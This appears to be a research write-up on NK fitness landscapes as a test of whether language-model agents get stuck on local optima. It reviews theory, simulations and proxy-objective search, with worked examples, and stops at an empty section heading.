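# NK fitness landscapes as a test of whether language-model agents get stuck on local optima under a proxy objective

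## The NK model and the problem of local optima

The NK model generates artificial search problems of adjustable difficulty. Each problem consists of N choices, usually yes-or-no, and a rule that scores every combination of them. K is the number of other choices that affect how much each choice adds to the score. When K is zero, the choices are independent, and the best combination can be found by settling them one at a time. As K rises, settings that were good separately stop being good together, and the scores come to resemble a mountain range with many peaks of different heights. The model comes from theoretical biology, where the score stood for the fitness of an organism or a protein, and researchers still call the assignment of scores a fitness landscape.

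The NK model is suited to studying whether a step-by-step search that has stopped improving its score has found the best combination or is stuck on a local optimum. A local optimum, or local peak, is a combination that no single change improves, although a better one exists further away. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

Getting stuck on local optima is a practical concern for language-model agents, systems in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a search task in which models often commit early to a local maximum and use most of their remaining budget to test nearby points, though the episodes it examines closely come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in machine-learning engineering, where agents do most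 of their strategic thinking in the first quarter of a run and then refine the approach they started with.

However, staying close to a good answer can be a sound strategy. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) reports that the most effective models in an evolutionary search were local refiners, which make frequent small gains, while a model that kept producing novel candidates failed to turn the novelty into better scores. So before calling an agent stuck, a researcher has to know that a better answer was available and roughly how far away it was. This is usually unknown on a real engineering task, but on a small NK landscape the researcher can find out by computing the score of every combination.

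### How the model assigns a score

The standard definition is the one that Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, give. Write a combination as a string x of N zeros and ones. Each position in the string has K partners, which are other positions whose settings bear on it. Each position also has its own table of contributions, with one entry for every joint setting of that position and its partners. That makes 2^(K+1) entries per table and N × 2^(K+1) in all. Every entry is an independent random draw from U(0,1), the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. To score a string, one looks up a single entry in each table and takes the mean:

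F(x) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Here cᵢ is the entry in position i's table for the current settings of i and its K partners. The random draws happen once, when the researcher generates the landscape, so the same string always has the same score.

Some papers, such as *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026), sum the contributions instead of averaging them. Summing changes the scale of the fitness values but not the ranking of strings. Each position can also have more than two possible values. For example, four positions with twenty possible letters each give 160,000 strings.

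N and K do not fully specify a landscape, which also depends on which positions are partners. A position's partners can be its neighbours along the string, which is often closed into a ring so that the last position is next to the first, or they can be chosen at random. Kauffman and Weinberger found that the basic structure of their landscapes hardly depended on this choice. Nowak and Krug (2015) study it as a variable in its own right in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*.

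At K=0, each table has two entries, one for 0 and one for 1, so a position's contribution doesn't depend on any other position. Barring ties, the only peak is the string with the higher-scoring value at every position. A random starting string already has about half of these values, so a searcher needs N/2 improving changes on average, which it can make in any order.

At the other extreme, K=N−1, every contribution depends on the whole string. Changing one position selects a different entry in all N tables, so a string's score gives no information about the scores of strings that differ from it in one position.

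For values of K in between, changing one position changes only part of the score. Each of the N tables depends on K+1 positions, so a change to one position replaces, on average, K+1 of the N contributions. With N=50, that is 3 contributions when K=2, so neighbouring strings have similar scores, but 41 when K=40. Biologists use the term epistasis when the effect of one choice depends on the settings of others, and K controls how much of it there is. As K increases, the number of peaks rises steeply, and the landscape changes from what Kauffman and Weinberger call a single-peaked "Fujiyama" to a many-peaked "badlands".

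### A landscape with three choices

Local optima can appear even in a landscape small enough to work out by hand. In this example, N=3, K=1, and the positions form a ring, so each position's contribution depends on its own setting and the next position's. A proper NK landscape of this size would have three tables with twelve randomly drawn entries in total. To keep the arithmetic short, all three positions here share one table with hand-picked entries. Written as own setting followed by next setting, 00 gives 0.6, 11 gives 0.9, 01 gives 0.3, and 10 gives 0.2.

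The string 000 contains the pair 00 three times, so its score is 0.600. The string 100 contains the pairs 10, 00 and 01, which contribute 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, so its score is their mean, 0.367. Because the positions form a ring and share a table, 010 and 001 have the same score as 100. The same calculation gives the scores of the remaining strings.

| String | Contributions, in some order | F | Single changes that improve it |
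|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | none |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.367 | all three |
| 110, 011, 101 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.467 | one, to 111 |
| 111 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.900 | none |

The landscape has two peaks. The string 111 has the highest score of all eight, and 000, which scores 0.600, is a local optimum because each of its three neighbours scores 0.367. Changing two positions of 000 gives 0.467, so only changing all three leads to a higher score. The escape depth of a local optimum is the smallest number of changes that leads to a higher-scoring string, and for 000 it is 3.

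The first position shows epistasis because whether 0 or 1 is the better setting depends on the other two positions. Switching it from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 0.233 when the other two are both 0 and raises it by 0.433 when they are both 1.

Escape depth varies between landscapes of the same size. Kauffman and Weinberger's illustration also has three positions, but with K=2 and a separate table for each position. Its peaks are 100, which scores 0.83, and 111, which scores 0.70. These differ in two positions, so a searcher on the lower peak must make two changes to reach a higher score.

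### Searching the landscape

Greedy local search changes one choice at a time, keeps only the changes that raise the score, and stops at the first peak it reaches. Kauffman and Weinberger use "greedy" only for the narrower rule of always taking the best available neighbour, which they contrast with picking a better neighbour at random. In the three-choice example, the best neighbour of 100 is 000, so the best-neighbour rule moves to the lower peak. The random rule does so only a third of the time; otherwise it moves to 110 or 101, and from there the only way up is 111. Averaged over all eight starting strings, the best-neighbour rule ends on the lower peak half the time and the random rule a quarter of the time.

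Search distance is the number of positions in which a new trial differs from the best string found so far (computer scientists call this the Hamming distance). Greedy local search always works at distance 1, but other searchers can change more positions at once, which affects what it means to be stuck. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, point out that the moves a searcher can make determine which solutions are neighbours. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The possible routes are the same whether a move exchanges two cities or four, but each route's neighbours are different. In the three-choice landscape, if we add a move that flips every position at once, 000 is no longer a peak, because the fitter string 111 is now its neighbour.

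A language-model agent here is a model that repeatedly proposes a string and receives a score. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested models in a minimal version of this loop, on a landscape with N=4, K=1 and a twenty-letter alphabet. In each round, the model received one prompt with the task and the full history of its trials and results, and returned four strings to try. It had no tools and no other memory. Such a loop allows changes of any size, so on a three-bit landscape the model could propose 111 straight after 000. If it keeps to distance 1 anyway, that tendency comes from the model, and an experimenter can measure it.

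The random tables also make NK landscapes useful for testing language models, which have been trained on a great deal of text about most well-known problems. That text may well describe NK landscapes, but it can't include the peak of a newly generated one. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* chose an NK landscape as its hardest test because there was no known mathematical structure to give the model, which had to rely on data from earlier searches.

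Exploration means trying something uncertain, and exploitation means using what already looks best. Researchers often study the two with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options with random payoffs. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) counts a bandit choice as exploitative if it goes to the option with the highest estimated average payoff. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) describes exploration as sacrificing short-term reward for longer-term understanding. The bandit definition of exploitation has to change for an NK landscape with exact scores, because an agent learns nothing from trying the same string twice. Exploitation there has to mean trying strings close to the best one so far, so search distance becomes a rough measure of how exploratory a trial is. The measure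 is rough because a distant trial can be either a random guess or a well-founded prediction.

The three-choice example has room for such a prediction. Suppose an agent knows that the positions form a ring and share one table, but doesn't know the entries. It tries 000 and sees 0.600, so the entry for 00 is 0.6. It tries 100 and sees 0.367. The three contributions must then sum to 1.1, so the entries for 01 and 10 together make 0.5. It tries 110 and sees 0.467, a sum of 1.4, and taking away the same 0.5 leaves 0.9 for the pair 11. The agent can now work out that 111 scores 0.900 without having tried it. Both trials after the first were worse than what it already had, and greedy local search would have thrown them away as failures. (With separate random tables the inference takes more trials, but the principle holds.)

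Whether an agent leaves a local optimum can depend on its planning horizon, the number of future steps it considers when choosing the next one. Suppose the agent knows the scores and must make one change at a time. Looking ahead from 000, it finds only 0.367 after one step and 0.467 after two, both lower than its current score. After three steps it finds 0.900 at 111, which makes the first downward step worth taking. An agent that can jump anywhere can reach 111 without planning, so its horizon is harder to infer from its behaviour.

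So far, the searcher has seen the same score that is used to judge its result, but in practice the two often differ. A coding agent may see how many tests a program passes, while the user cares whether the program works. The true objective, F, is the value by which someone judges the result. A proxy objective, P, is the score the searcher sees and tries to raise, and it only partly tracks F. A searcher can then do badly by stopping on a low peak of P, or by reaching the highest peak of P if the string there is poor by F. In the second case, getting stuck on a lower peak may even have limited the damage.

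In the experiment by Karim and Keon, agents saw readings that scattered around a hidden true value with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. Repeating a reading averages out this kind of noise, but it doesn't correct the error in a proxy that measures the wrong thing.

### Where the model came from

The geneticist Sewall Wright presented the picture of peaks and valleys at a genetics congress in 1932. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, recounts that the organiser, Wright's mentor E. M. East, feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics without pictures. Wright first drew 32 gene combinations as the corners of a many-sided figure, each one step from five others. He then drew the contour map that became famous. On such a map, he wrote, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie beyond the valleys. Wright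 considered escape from lower peaks the central problem of evolution. He proposed that a species solves it by breaking up into small local populations, which drift off their peak by chance until one comes within reach of another peak.

Pigliucci has two objections to this. The first is that the map is misleading, because gene combinations don't lie side by side on a continuous surface. This objection doesn't apply to the NK model, which needs no surface because it defines a string's neighbours as the strings one change away. The second is that a lower peak may not be a problem for a species that survives on it, since natural selection may only weed out the unfit. That seems fair for species. It is harder to defend for an agent whose task is to make a score as high as possible, although a user might still be content with a good peak that isn't the best.

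In 1987 Kauffman and Levin turned the picture into a general framework of entities, neighbours and uphill walks. They worked out the mathematics for landscapes on which neighbouring scores are unrelated, as they are when K=N−1. They also noted that most real landscapes are not like that, and that there was no immediate prospect of a universal theory for the rest. The NK model supplied a family of landscapes on which neighbouring scores can be related. The 1989 article by Kauffman and Weinberger is a standard reference for it, though they credit the model to slightly earlier work by Kauffman and colleagues. They applied the model to the immune system, which improves its antibodies by mutation and selection. Antibodies mature in about six to eight mutational steps, and the model reproduced walks of that length with K at about 40, which would mean that about 40 other amino acids affect the contribution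 of each one.

Levinthal applied rugged landscapes to organisations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). In his model, the string represents a firm's attributes, and the score measures how well they work together. Firms that adapt locally end up on different peaks depending on where they start, so a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect on its later form. Tightly coupled organisations, in which many attributes depend on one another, fail at high rates when the environment changes.

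## What theory and simulation show about local search as K grows

As K grows, local search on an NK landscape stops at peaks that score further below the best string. This gap is zero at K=0 and wide at K=N−1. The score at the peak, however, rises as K goes from 0 to about 4, and only then begins to fall. The common claim that local search does worse as K grows is therefore true of the gap, but true of the score only once K passes about 4.

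### How closely neighbouring scores are related

Local search works to the extent that good strings have good neighbours, and K controls how far they do. When two strings differ in one position, N−K−1 of their N contributions are, on average, the same. If σ² is the variance of a single table entry, a score has variance σ²/N, because it is the mean of N independent entries. The two scores vary together only through the contributions they share, so their covariance is (N−K−1)σ²/N². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between neighbours:

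ρ = 1 − (K+1)/N

With N=10, the correlation is 0.9 at K=0, 0.4 at K=5 and 0 at K=9. It is below 1 at K=0 because each change still replaces one of the ten contributions.

When a trial changes d positions, a contribution keeps its value only if none of the K+1 positions it depends on is among the d. The correlation is then a product of d factors, (1 − (K+1)/N) × (1 − (K+1)/(N−1)) and so on. At N=10 and K=5, it drops from 0.4 at distance 1 to 0.13 at distance 2 and 0.03 at distance 3. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues point out in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) that this formula holds however the partners are arranged, as long as each position has its own table and K partners.

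A landscape can have a high correlation and still have many peaks. The correlation is 0.9 both for N=10 and K=0, where there is a single peak, and for N=1,000 and K=99, where there can be too many peaks to list.

### Peaks and uphill walks

At K=N−1, a string and its N neighbours have N+1 independent scores, each equally likely to be the highest. A given string is therefore a peak with probability 1/(N+1), and the expected number of peaks among all 2^N strings is 2^N/(N+1). This is about 93 of 1,024 strings for N=10 and about 50,000 of roughly a million for N=20, so the number of peaks grows with N even though their share falls.

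Between the extremes, exact counts are available for one special arrangement, the block pattern, in which the positions fall into separate groups of K+1 that interact only within the group. Each group is a small landscape of maximum ruggedness. A string is a peak only if every group is at one of its own peaks, so the counts multiply. With N=10 this gives:

| K | Correlation between neighbours | Expected number of peaks (block pattern) |
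|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 28 |
| 9 | 0 | 93 |

As the number of peaks grows, the average walk shortens from N/2 steps at K=0 to about ln N at K=N−1, if the walker picks at random among the better neighbours. This is because each step shrinks the fraction of strings that beat the current one. A randomly chosen better neighbour is equally likely to rank anywhere within that fraction, so each step multiplies the fraction by a random number between 0 and 1, whose natural logarithm is −1 on average. The walk runs out of better neighbours when the fraction is down to about 1/N, which takes about ln N steps. For N=256, that is between five and six steps, compared with 128 on the smooth landscape.

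The length of a walk depends heavily on the rule for choosing among better neighbours. Nowak and Krug compare the random rule with the best-neighbour rule (steepest ascent) and with a "reluctant" walk, which takes the smallest available improvement. At K=N−1, steepest ascent stops after about 1.72 steps however large N is, because the best of N neighbours is so good that few strings around it are better. The reluctant walk takes about N/2 steps. Even a short walk requires at least N trials, since a searcher has to test all N neighbours to confirm that it is on a peak.

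Often no choice of uphill steps could have reached the best string. Hwang and colleagues review the results for a walker that starts with every position set opposite to the best string. At K=N−1 and large N, an uphill route exists on only about 12% of landscapes, even if the walker may change a position and later change it back. If each position may change only once, the probability that a route exists falls towards zero as N grows, roughly as (ln N)/N.

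Uphill walks can still get stuck when K is small, if N is very large. Suppose that, for some pair of positions, the settings 00 and 11 are both better than 01 and 10, whatever the rest of the string contains. No uphill walk can get from 00 to 11, because changing one position at a time means passing through 01 or 10, which lowers fitness. Hwang and colleagues prove that under the usual partner patterns, with K fixed at 1 or more, at least one such pair almost certainly exists once N is large enough. The N required can be very large. In simulations with adjacent or random partners and sufficiently high K, the best string became easier to reach as N grew, which they attributed to the limited sizes simulated.

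### The height of the peaks and the gap to the best string

At K=0 there is only one peak, and it has the larger of the two entries in every table. The larger of two draws from U(0,1) averages 2/3, so this peak scores about 0.667. Raising K enlarges the tables, and the best entry averages 0.8 in a table of four (K=1) and 0.89 in a table of eight (K=2), so each table can add more to the score. But the tables now share positions, and the setting that picks the best entry in one may pick a poor entry in another.

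At small K, the extra choice outweighs the conflicts. Amri Sakhri, Goëffon and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution*, ran a climber that always takes the best improving change and makes one random change when it is stuck. With N=64 and a limit of 128 moves, the best score it found averaged 0.700 at K=1, 0.716 at K=2, 0.718 at K=4 and 0.706 at K=8. All four are above the 0.667 that a perfect search would reach at K=0. Nowak and Krug found that scores from plain uphill walks at N=256 also rise and then fall as K grows, and are highest at small K. Kauffman's earlier simulations showed the same pattern in the height of typical peaks, which rises at first and then falls back towards the average.

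These figures give the height of the peaks but not how much higher the searcher could have gone. At K=N−1 both can be calculated, because every score is an independent average of N uniform draws. A typical peak's score is the highest of N+1 such averages, and the best string's score is the highest of 2^N.

| Landscape | Mean score of a peak | Expected score of the best string | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
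| K=0, any N | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| N=10, K=9 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| N=100, K=99 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| N=1,000, K=999 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

At N=10, the height of a typical peak hardly changes between the smoothest landscape and the most rugged. Nearly all of the gap between a typical peak and the best string comes from the best string's fitness rising. On the larger landscapes, typical peaks also get lower as ruggedness increases.

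As a system gains more parts that all depend on one another, the peaks that local search can reach fall towards 0.5, the average of all strings. Kauffman called this the complexity catastrophe. *NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1997) gives Weinberger's approximation for the mean height of a peak when K is large, 0.5 + 0.289 × √(2 ln(K+1)/(K+1)). The approximation is slightly high at moderate sizes (0.59 for K=99, where the direct calculation gives 0.57), but it shows that the decline comes from K, not N. A system can grow without its peaks falling if each part depends on only a few others, as *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* also notes.

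The word "catastrophe" somewhat overstates what happens to the searcher. Averaging more independent draws squeezes all scores towards 0.5, including those of good strings. Measured by rank, peaks improve as N grows. At K=N−1 a typical peak beats all but about 1/N of strings, and Nowak and Krug calculate that steepest ascent does better, ending on average within the top 0.4/N. With N=100 that is the top 0.4% of strings, although the score is under 0.6. Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999) argue in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model of Genome Evolution* that the catastrophe follows inevitably from the model's mathematical assumptions, not from evolution. A low score at high K is therefore weak evidence about a searcher until someone compares it with the best string's score or the distribution of scores.

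### The same K with different partners

The choice of partners can change the number of peaks enormously, although Kauffman and Weinberger thought it hardly mattered. They were right about the correlation between neighbours, which is 0.94 under every pattern when N=64 and K=3. With those values, the block pattern has 16 groups of four positions, each with 3.2 peaks on average, which gives about 120 million peaks in all. In the pattern that Hwang and colleagues call a star, the same three positions are the partners of nearly all the others. Once those three are set, no remaining position affects any other, so a searcher can settle each one separately. The star therefore has at most eight peaks, one for each setting of the three central positions.

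In simulations by Nowak and Krug, random partners gave the longest walks and the highest end points, blocks gave the shortest and lowest, and adjacent partners came in between. Peaks also cluster more in the block pattern than in the random pattern. On landscapes with N=128 and intermediate K, a peak in the block pattern had almost 50 times as many other peaks two changes away as a peak in the random pattern.

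They also found that with random partners and certain values of K, the order of the walking rules reverses, and the reluctant walk ends at higher fitness than steepest ascent. Taking the largest available gain at each step can lead a searcher to a peak too early.

### How hard it is to find the best string

Local search uses only scores, but someone who knows the tables can sometimes find the best string directly. Whether they can depends almost entirely on the pattern of partners.

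Weinberger showed that dynamic programming finds the global optimum when each position's partners are adjacent to it. The method moves along the string one position at a time. Of the settings already chosen, only the last K affect the contributions still to be added. So for each of the 2^K ways of setting those K positions, the method needs to keep only the best partial string that ends that way. If the string closes into a ring, it must also try every setting of the K positions next to the cut. The work grows exponentially with K but only linearly with N, so a string of a thousand choices with K=2 is easy to solve, although it has about 10^301 possible settings.

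This shortcut fails when a position's partners can be anywhere along the string, because they may lie far behind or far ahead. Altenberg reports that in the 1990s Thompson and Wright found a method for K=1 that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of N. They proved that the problem is NP-complete for K=2, and Weinberger proved the same for K of 3 or more. Every problem with quickly checkable solutions can be converted into an NP-complete one, and no known method solves all cases of any NP-complete problem in polynomial time. These results concern the worst landscapes in the class, and a randomly drawn landscape may be easier. Adjacency gives little benefit to a climber that changes one choice at a time, because its walks look much the same whether partners are adjacent or anywhere along the string.

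Local search can fail to reach even a local peak in a reasonable time. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) proves that for K of 2 or more, there are NK landscapes on which every uphill path from some starting strings is exponentially long. It also shows that finding a local peak is PLS-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in a standard class of local search problems. If some problem in that class has no polynomial-time solution, as complexity theorists generally assume, then no search process can quickly find a local peak on every landscape with K=2. Kaznatcheev's 2019 article in *Genetics* presents such cases as an ultimate constraint on evolution, since a population may keep climbing indefinitely without reaching a peak.

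This is consistent with the short walks described above, because those are averages over random tables, while Kaznatcheev's landscapes have tables chosen to make the path long. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) treats the length of uphill paths as a separate question from the number of peaks, because a path can be impractically long even on a landscape with a single peak, and describes it as underexplored. Other landscapes have only short uphill paths. In sign epistasis, the setting of one position determines whether a change at another helps or hurts, as in the three-choice example. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints to understand the complexity of local search* (2019) reports that if links of this kind form a tree, with no closed loops, any sequence of improving moves reaches a peak quickly. A searcher with a limited number of trials that stops below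 the best string may be on a peak, or it may have run out of trials on the way up. Testing the neighbours of its final string tells the two apart.

### Ways off a local peak

As K rises, peaks become more numerous but also easier to leave. At K=N−1, all strings have independent scores. A peak is the best of N+1 strings (itself and its N neighbors), and there are N(N−1)/2 more strings at distance 2. The chance that none of those is higher than the peak is (N+1)/(N+1+N(N−1)/2). For N=10 this is 11/56, so about 80% of peaks have an escape depth of 2. For N=100, 98% do. The difficulty is finding a pair of changes that leads to a higher string, among 45 possible pairs for N=10 and 4,950 for N=100.

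A searcher limited to single changes can use such an exit only by first accepting a loss. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023), in *Mendelian explorations*, simulated this with N=12. Their agents started from the worst string and tried one change at a time. Some kept only improvements, while others also accepted a limited loss with a probability of 5%. On the smooth landscape (K=0), the strict climbers all found the best string, and accepting losses only made agents do worse. On the rugged one (K=7), the strict climbers soon got stuck, while the others kept improving slowly. Marengo and colleagues also measured how often a worse neighbour of a random string has a neighbour better than the original string. This probability rose linearly with K, so a loss, which is a reliable warning on a smooth landscape, is a much weaker one on a rugged landscape.

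When the agents saw scores with random error added, accepting losses no longer made a significant difference. The error was already making them accept worse strings by mistake.

Long jumps avoid the valley. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes versions of the uphill walk that weigh the size of a gain against the number of changes needed to reach it, and "adaptive flights" that go directly from one peak to another. Random jumps are less promising. If a searcher on a peak of 0.72 with N=64 and K=4 changes eight positions at random, about half of the contributions stay the same, and the new string scores about 0.61 on average. If it changes half the string, almost all of the contributions change and the average is 0.51. The scores of random strings have a standard deviation of only 0.036 here, so a random jump of that length would have to score about six standard deviations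 above the mean to beat the peak. Random jumps help at the start of a search, when the current string is no better than average. Later, a jump has to be guided by some knowledge of which settings go together.

Restarting from a new random string has a similar limit. Suppose that on the block landscape with 16 blocks of four, a climb finds the best setting of any given block half the time. It gets all 16 right once in 65,536 climbs on average. Yet ten climbs together would include the best setting of every block about 98% of the time. A searcher that knew where the blocks were could combine the best version of each, and recombination can do this for a population. Altenberg notes that exchanging whole blocks between strings amounts to searching a smooth landscape, while making single changes still runs into all the conflicts inside each block.

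Searching with a population helps only as long as its members differ. Altenberg reports a simulation by Bergman and colleagues in which individuals lived along a line and mated and dispersed over shorter or longer distances. The more rugged the landscape, the more the population gained from being subdivided, which supports Wright's proposal. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) modelled 100 firms on landscapes with N=48. A firm learned from others only when no single change improved its own position. Copying the best firm it could see got a firm off its peak but brought all the firms to the same few peaks, and the population's diversity fell by 0.140 on their measure. Diversity fell by 0.060 when firms instead chose from a shared stock of partial practices after checking which one suited them. Cutting diversity to the lowest level in the model reduced the best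 score found about thirteen times as much as drawing the practices from random firms instead of leading ones did.

### A search rule learned by a neural network

Which of these methods is best depends on K, which a searcher doesn't usually know. Amri Sakhri and colleagues tested whether a learning process would find suitable rules without being given any. They trained a very small neural network, with 81 to 91 adjustable numbers, to choose the next single change using information about the scores of the current string and its neighbours, with no memory of earlier moves. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network to maximise the best score reached in 2N moves, so a temporary drop in score was not penalised if it led to a higher one. They ran the training separately for each combination of N and K. The rules therefore suit their landscapes because of training, and no single network detects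 ruggedness and changes its behaviour.

At K=1 and K=2, the network learned to take the best improvement nearly every time and scored about the same as the best-improvement climber. In the K=2 run shown in the study, it reached a peak after about 25 moves and never left. The peaks on these landscapes have wide slopes, and a rule without memory that changes one position at a time has little chance of leaving a peak.

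At K=4 and K=8 it learned to take a small or middling improvement while any were available, and to make the worst possible change once on a peak. Undoing that change would then often give the largest gain, so a rule that prefers moderate gains climbs away in another direction instead. The preference for moderate gains fits the finding that reluctant walks can end higher than steepest ascent.

For N=64, the version of the rule that used only the ranking of the neighbours averaged 0.742 at K=4 and 0.739 at K=8, while the best-improvement climber scored 0.718 and 0.706. The rule's score hardly fell on the same landscapes with the same number of moves, so much of the climber's decline is due to how it searches. The study doesn't report the best possible scores, so we don't know how far either method falls short of them.

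The learned rule for rugged landscapes did poorly on smooth ones, where one bad move isn't enough to leave a peak. Amri Sakhri and colleagues also tested rules trained at N=64 and K=8 on a different family of yes-or-no problems, whose scores have a much larger range. The version that used rankings generally beat the simple climbers there too, but a version trained on raw score differences failed almost completely. On one set of these problems, it averaged about −3, while the best-improvement climber averaged 187.

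## Simulations of search under a proxy objective

The simulations described so far let the searcher see the true objective F. When it sees a proxy P instead, its shortfall splits into two parts, one due to the proxy and one due to the search:

F(best) − F(found) = [F(best) − F(proxy's best)] + [F(proxy's best) − F(found)]

Here "best" is the string with the highest F, "proxy's best" is the string with the highest P, and "found" is the string where the searcher stopped. The first bracket is the proxy loss, the true value lost because P is highest at a different string from F. It can't be negative, since no string has a higher F than the best one. The second bracket is the search loss, the true value lost by stopping before reaching the proxy's best string. It can be negative, because the found string may have a higher F than the proxy's best.

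In the table for the three-choice landscape, for example, the pair 00 contributes 0.6 and the pair 11 contributes 0.9. Suppose the proxy's table swaps these two values and leaves the others unchanged.

| String | P (what the searcher sees) | F (what counts) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0.467 | 0.367 |
| 110, 011, 101 | 0.367 | 0.467 |
| 111 | 0.600 | 0.900 |

A perfect maximiser of P ends at 000, where the true value is 0.600. The highest true value is 0.900, so the proxy loss is 0.300. A greedy searcher that starts at 110 and takes the best neighbour moves to 111 and gets stuck, because every neighbour of 111 has a lower P, 0.367. Although 111 is the lower of the proxy's two peaks, it has the highest true value, so the search loss is −0.300 and cancels the proxy loss.

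Methods that are better at maximising this proxy end with lower true values. The best-neighbour rule ends with an average true value of 0.750 over all eight starting strings. The rule that picks an improving neighbour at random averages 0.675, because it reaches the proxy's higher peak more often. The perfect maximiser always ends with 0.600.

The proxy P has a correlation of 0.47 with the true value F across the eight strings, and even the perfect maximiser of P finds a string with a higher F than the average of 0.500. But an experimenter who recorded only F would rate the stuck searcher as the best of the three. The experimenter would also need to record P to distinguish a good search from a failed search that happened to reach a high F.

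### Pursuing one goal out of many

The closest thing to a proxy experiment in the older NK literature is a management paper, *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009). The paper starts from a disagreement about performance measures. The economist Michael Jensen had argued that managers cannot make reasoned decisions when they have several goals to maximise, yet firms commonly track fifty or sixty top-level measures.

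In their model, an organisation is a string of 24 yes-or-no decisions divided among four departments. Each of its G goals has its own independently drawn tables, so the goals are unrelated apart from small chance correlations. The true objective is the mean score over all G goals, but nobody in the model computes it while searching. In each of 250 periods, a randomly chosen department tries changing one decision and keeps the change only if it improves every goal. Ethiraj and Levinthal also state the rule as improving at least one goal and harming none, which is equivalent in practice because ties almost never happen with continuous random draws. They repeated each experiment 250 times.

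In a "simple" organisation, where no decision depends on another, the final score was about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two. With eight goals it stayed at its starting value of 0.5. Ethiraj and Levinthal call this a freeze, in which the organisation never moves because almost every change harms at least one goal.

A short calculation reproduces these figures. For each goal, changing an independent decision is equally likely to help or harm, so it helps all G goals with probability 1/2^G. When it helps them all, the decision's contribution to each goal rises by 1/3 on average, the expected gap between two draws from U(0,1). The final score is therefore 0.5 + (1/3)/2^G, or 0.667, 0.583 and 0.501 for one, two and eight goals. With eight goals, about 91% of random starting strings have no acceptable change among their 24 neighbours.

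Ethiraj and Levinthal then let a "complex" organisation, with 120 dependencies among its decisions (an average K of 5), pursue one randomly chosen goal and ignore the rest. They still judged it by the mean over all the goals. This ended the freeze, but the improvement shrank as the number of ignored goals grew.

The reason is easiest to see with independent decisions. Pursuing one goal raises that goal from 0.5 to 0.667. The other goals are unrelated to it, so the changes help them as often as they harm them, and they stay at 0.5 on average. The mean over all the goals therefore rises by 1/G of the gain in the pursued one. The table compares this with the freeze rule and with a searcher that pursues the mean directly, all for independent decisions.

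| Goals | Every goal must improve | Pursue one goal | Pursue the mean | Correlation of one goal with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.617 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.582 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.501 | 0.521 | 0.558 | 0.35 |

In the last column, the pursued goal is a proxy for the mean. If the G goals are unrelated and each has variance s², the covariance between one of them and their mean is s²/G, because the goal covaries only with its own share of the mean. The mean has standard deviation s/√G. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 1/√G.

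So a proxy that correlates with the true objective at only 0.35 can beat a rule that takes all eight goals into account. This is due more to the weakness of the rule than to the strength of the proxy, because a searcher able to pursue the mean does much better than either. Ethiraj and Levinthal accept that much of their result disappears if people can combine goals into a single number, but they cite psychological evidence that people struggle to do this. Assuming the same difficulty is less natural for a program that can add up eight scores, though instructions that forbid any metric from getting worse would impose the same rule.

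Ethiraj and Levinthal also tried giving each department its own goals, and changing the whole organisation's goal at intervals. With four goals, both methods worked about as well as pursuing a single goal throughout. With eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best, because every goal had someone pursuing it. Changing the goal sharply lowered the overall score, because the organisation had climbed to a peak for the old goal and lost some of that gain when it pursued the new one. With eight goals, the organisation switched every 32 periods, too often for local search to make much progress.

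The results, including the freeze, also held when Ethiraj and Levinthal varied the search distance by letting the organisation try changing a quarter of its decisions at once every 25 periods. An agent can look stuck on a local optimum when its rule for accepting changes is stopping it.

Complex organisations scored slightly higher than simple ones when both had one, two or four goals. Ethiraj and Levinthal attribute this to dependencies that move the organisation off inferior peaks, but that doesn't fit the model, in which a simple organisation with one goal has no inferior peaks. A likelier reason is that dependencies enlarge the tables and so raise the peaks, as happens on ordinary NK landscapes at small K.

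The ignored goals stayed level on average only because they were unrelated to the pursued one. Ethiraj and Levinthal found that pursuing a single goal hurt the others on landscapes where the goals happened to be negatively correlated, and that changing the goal periodically worked better there. Where the correlation was positive, pursuing a single goal worked best. The experimenter therefore needs to be able to set the correlation between the goal a searcher pursues and the goals it ignores.

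### Setting the correlation between two objectives

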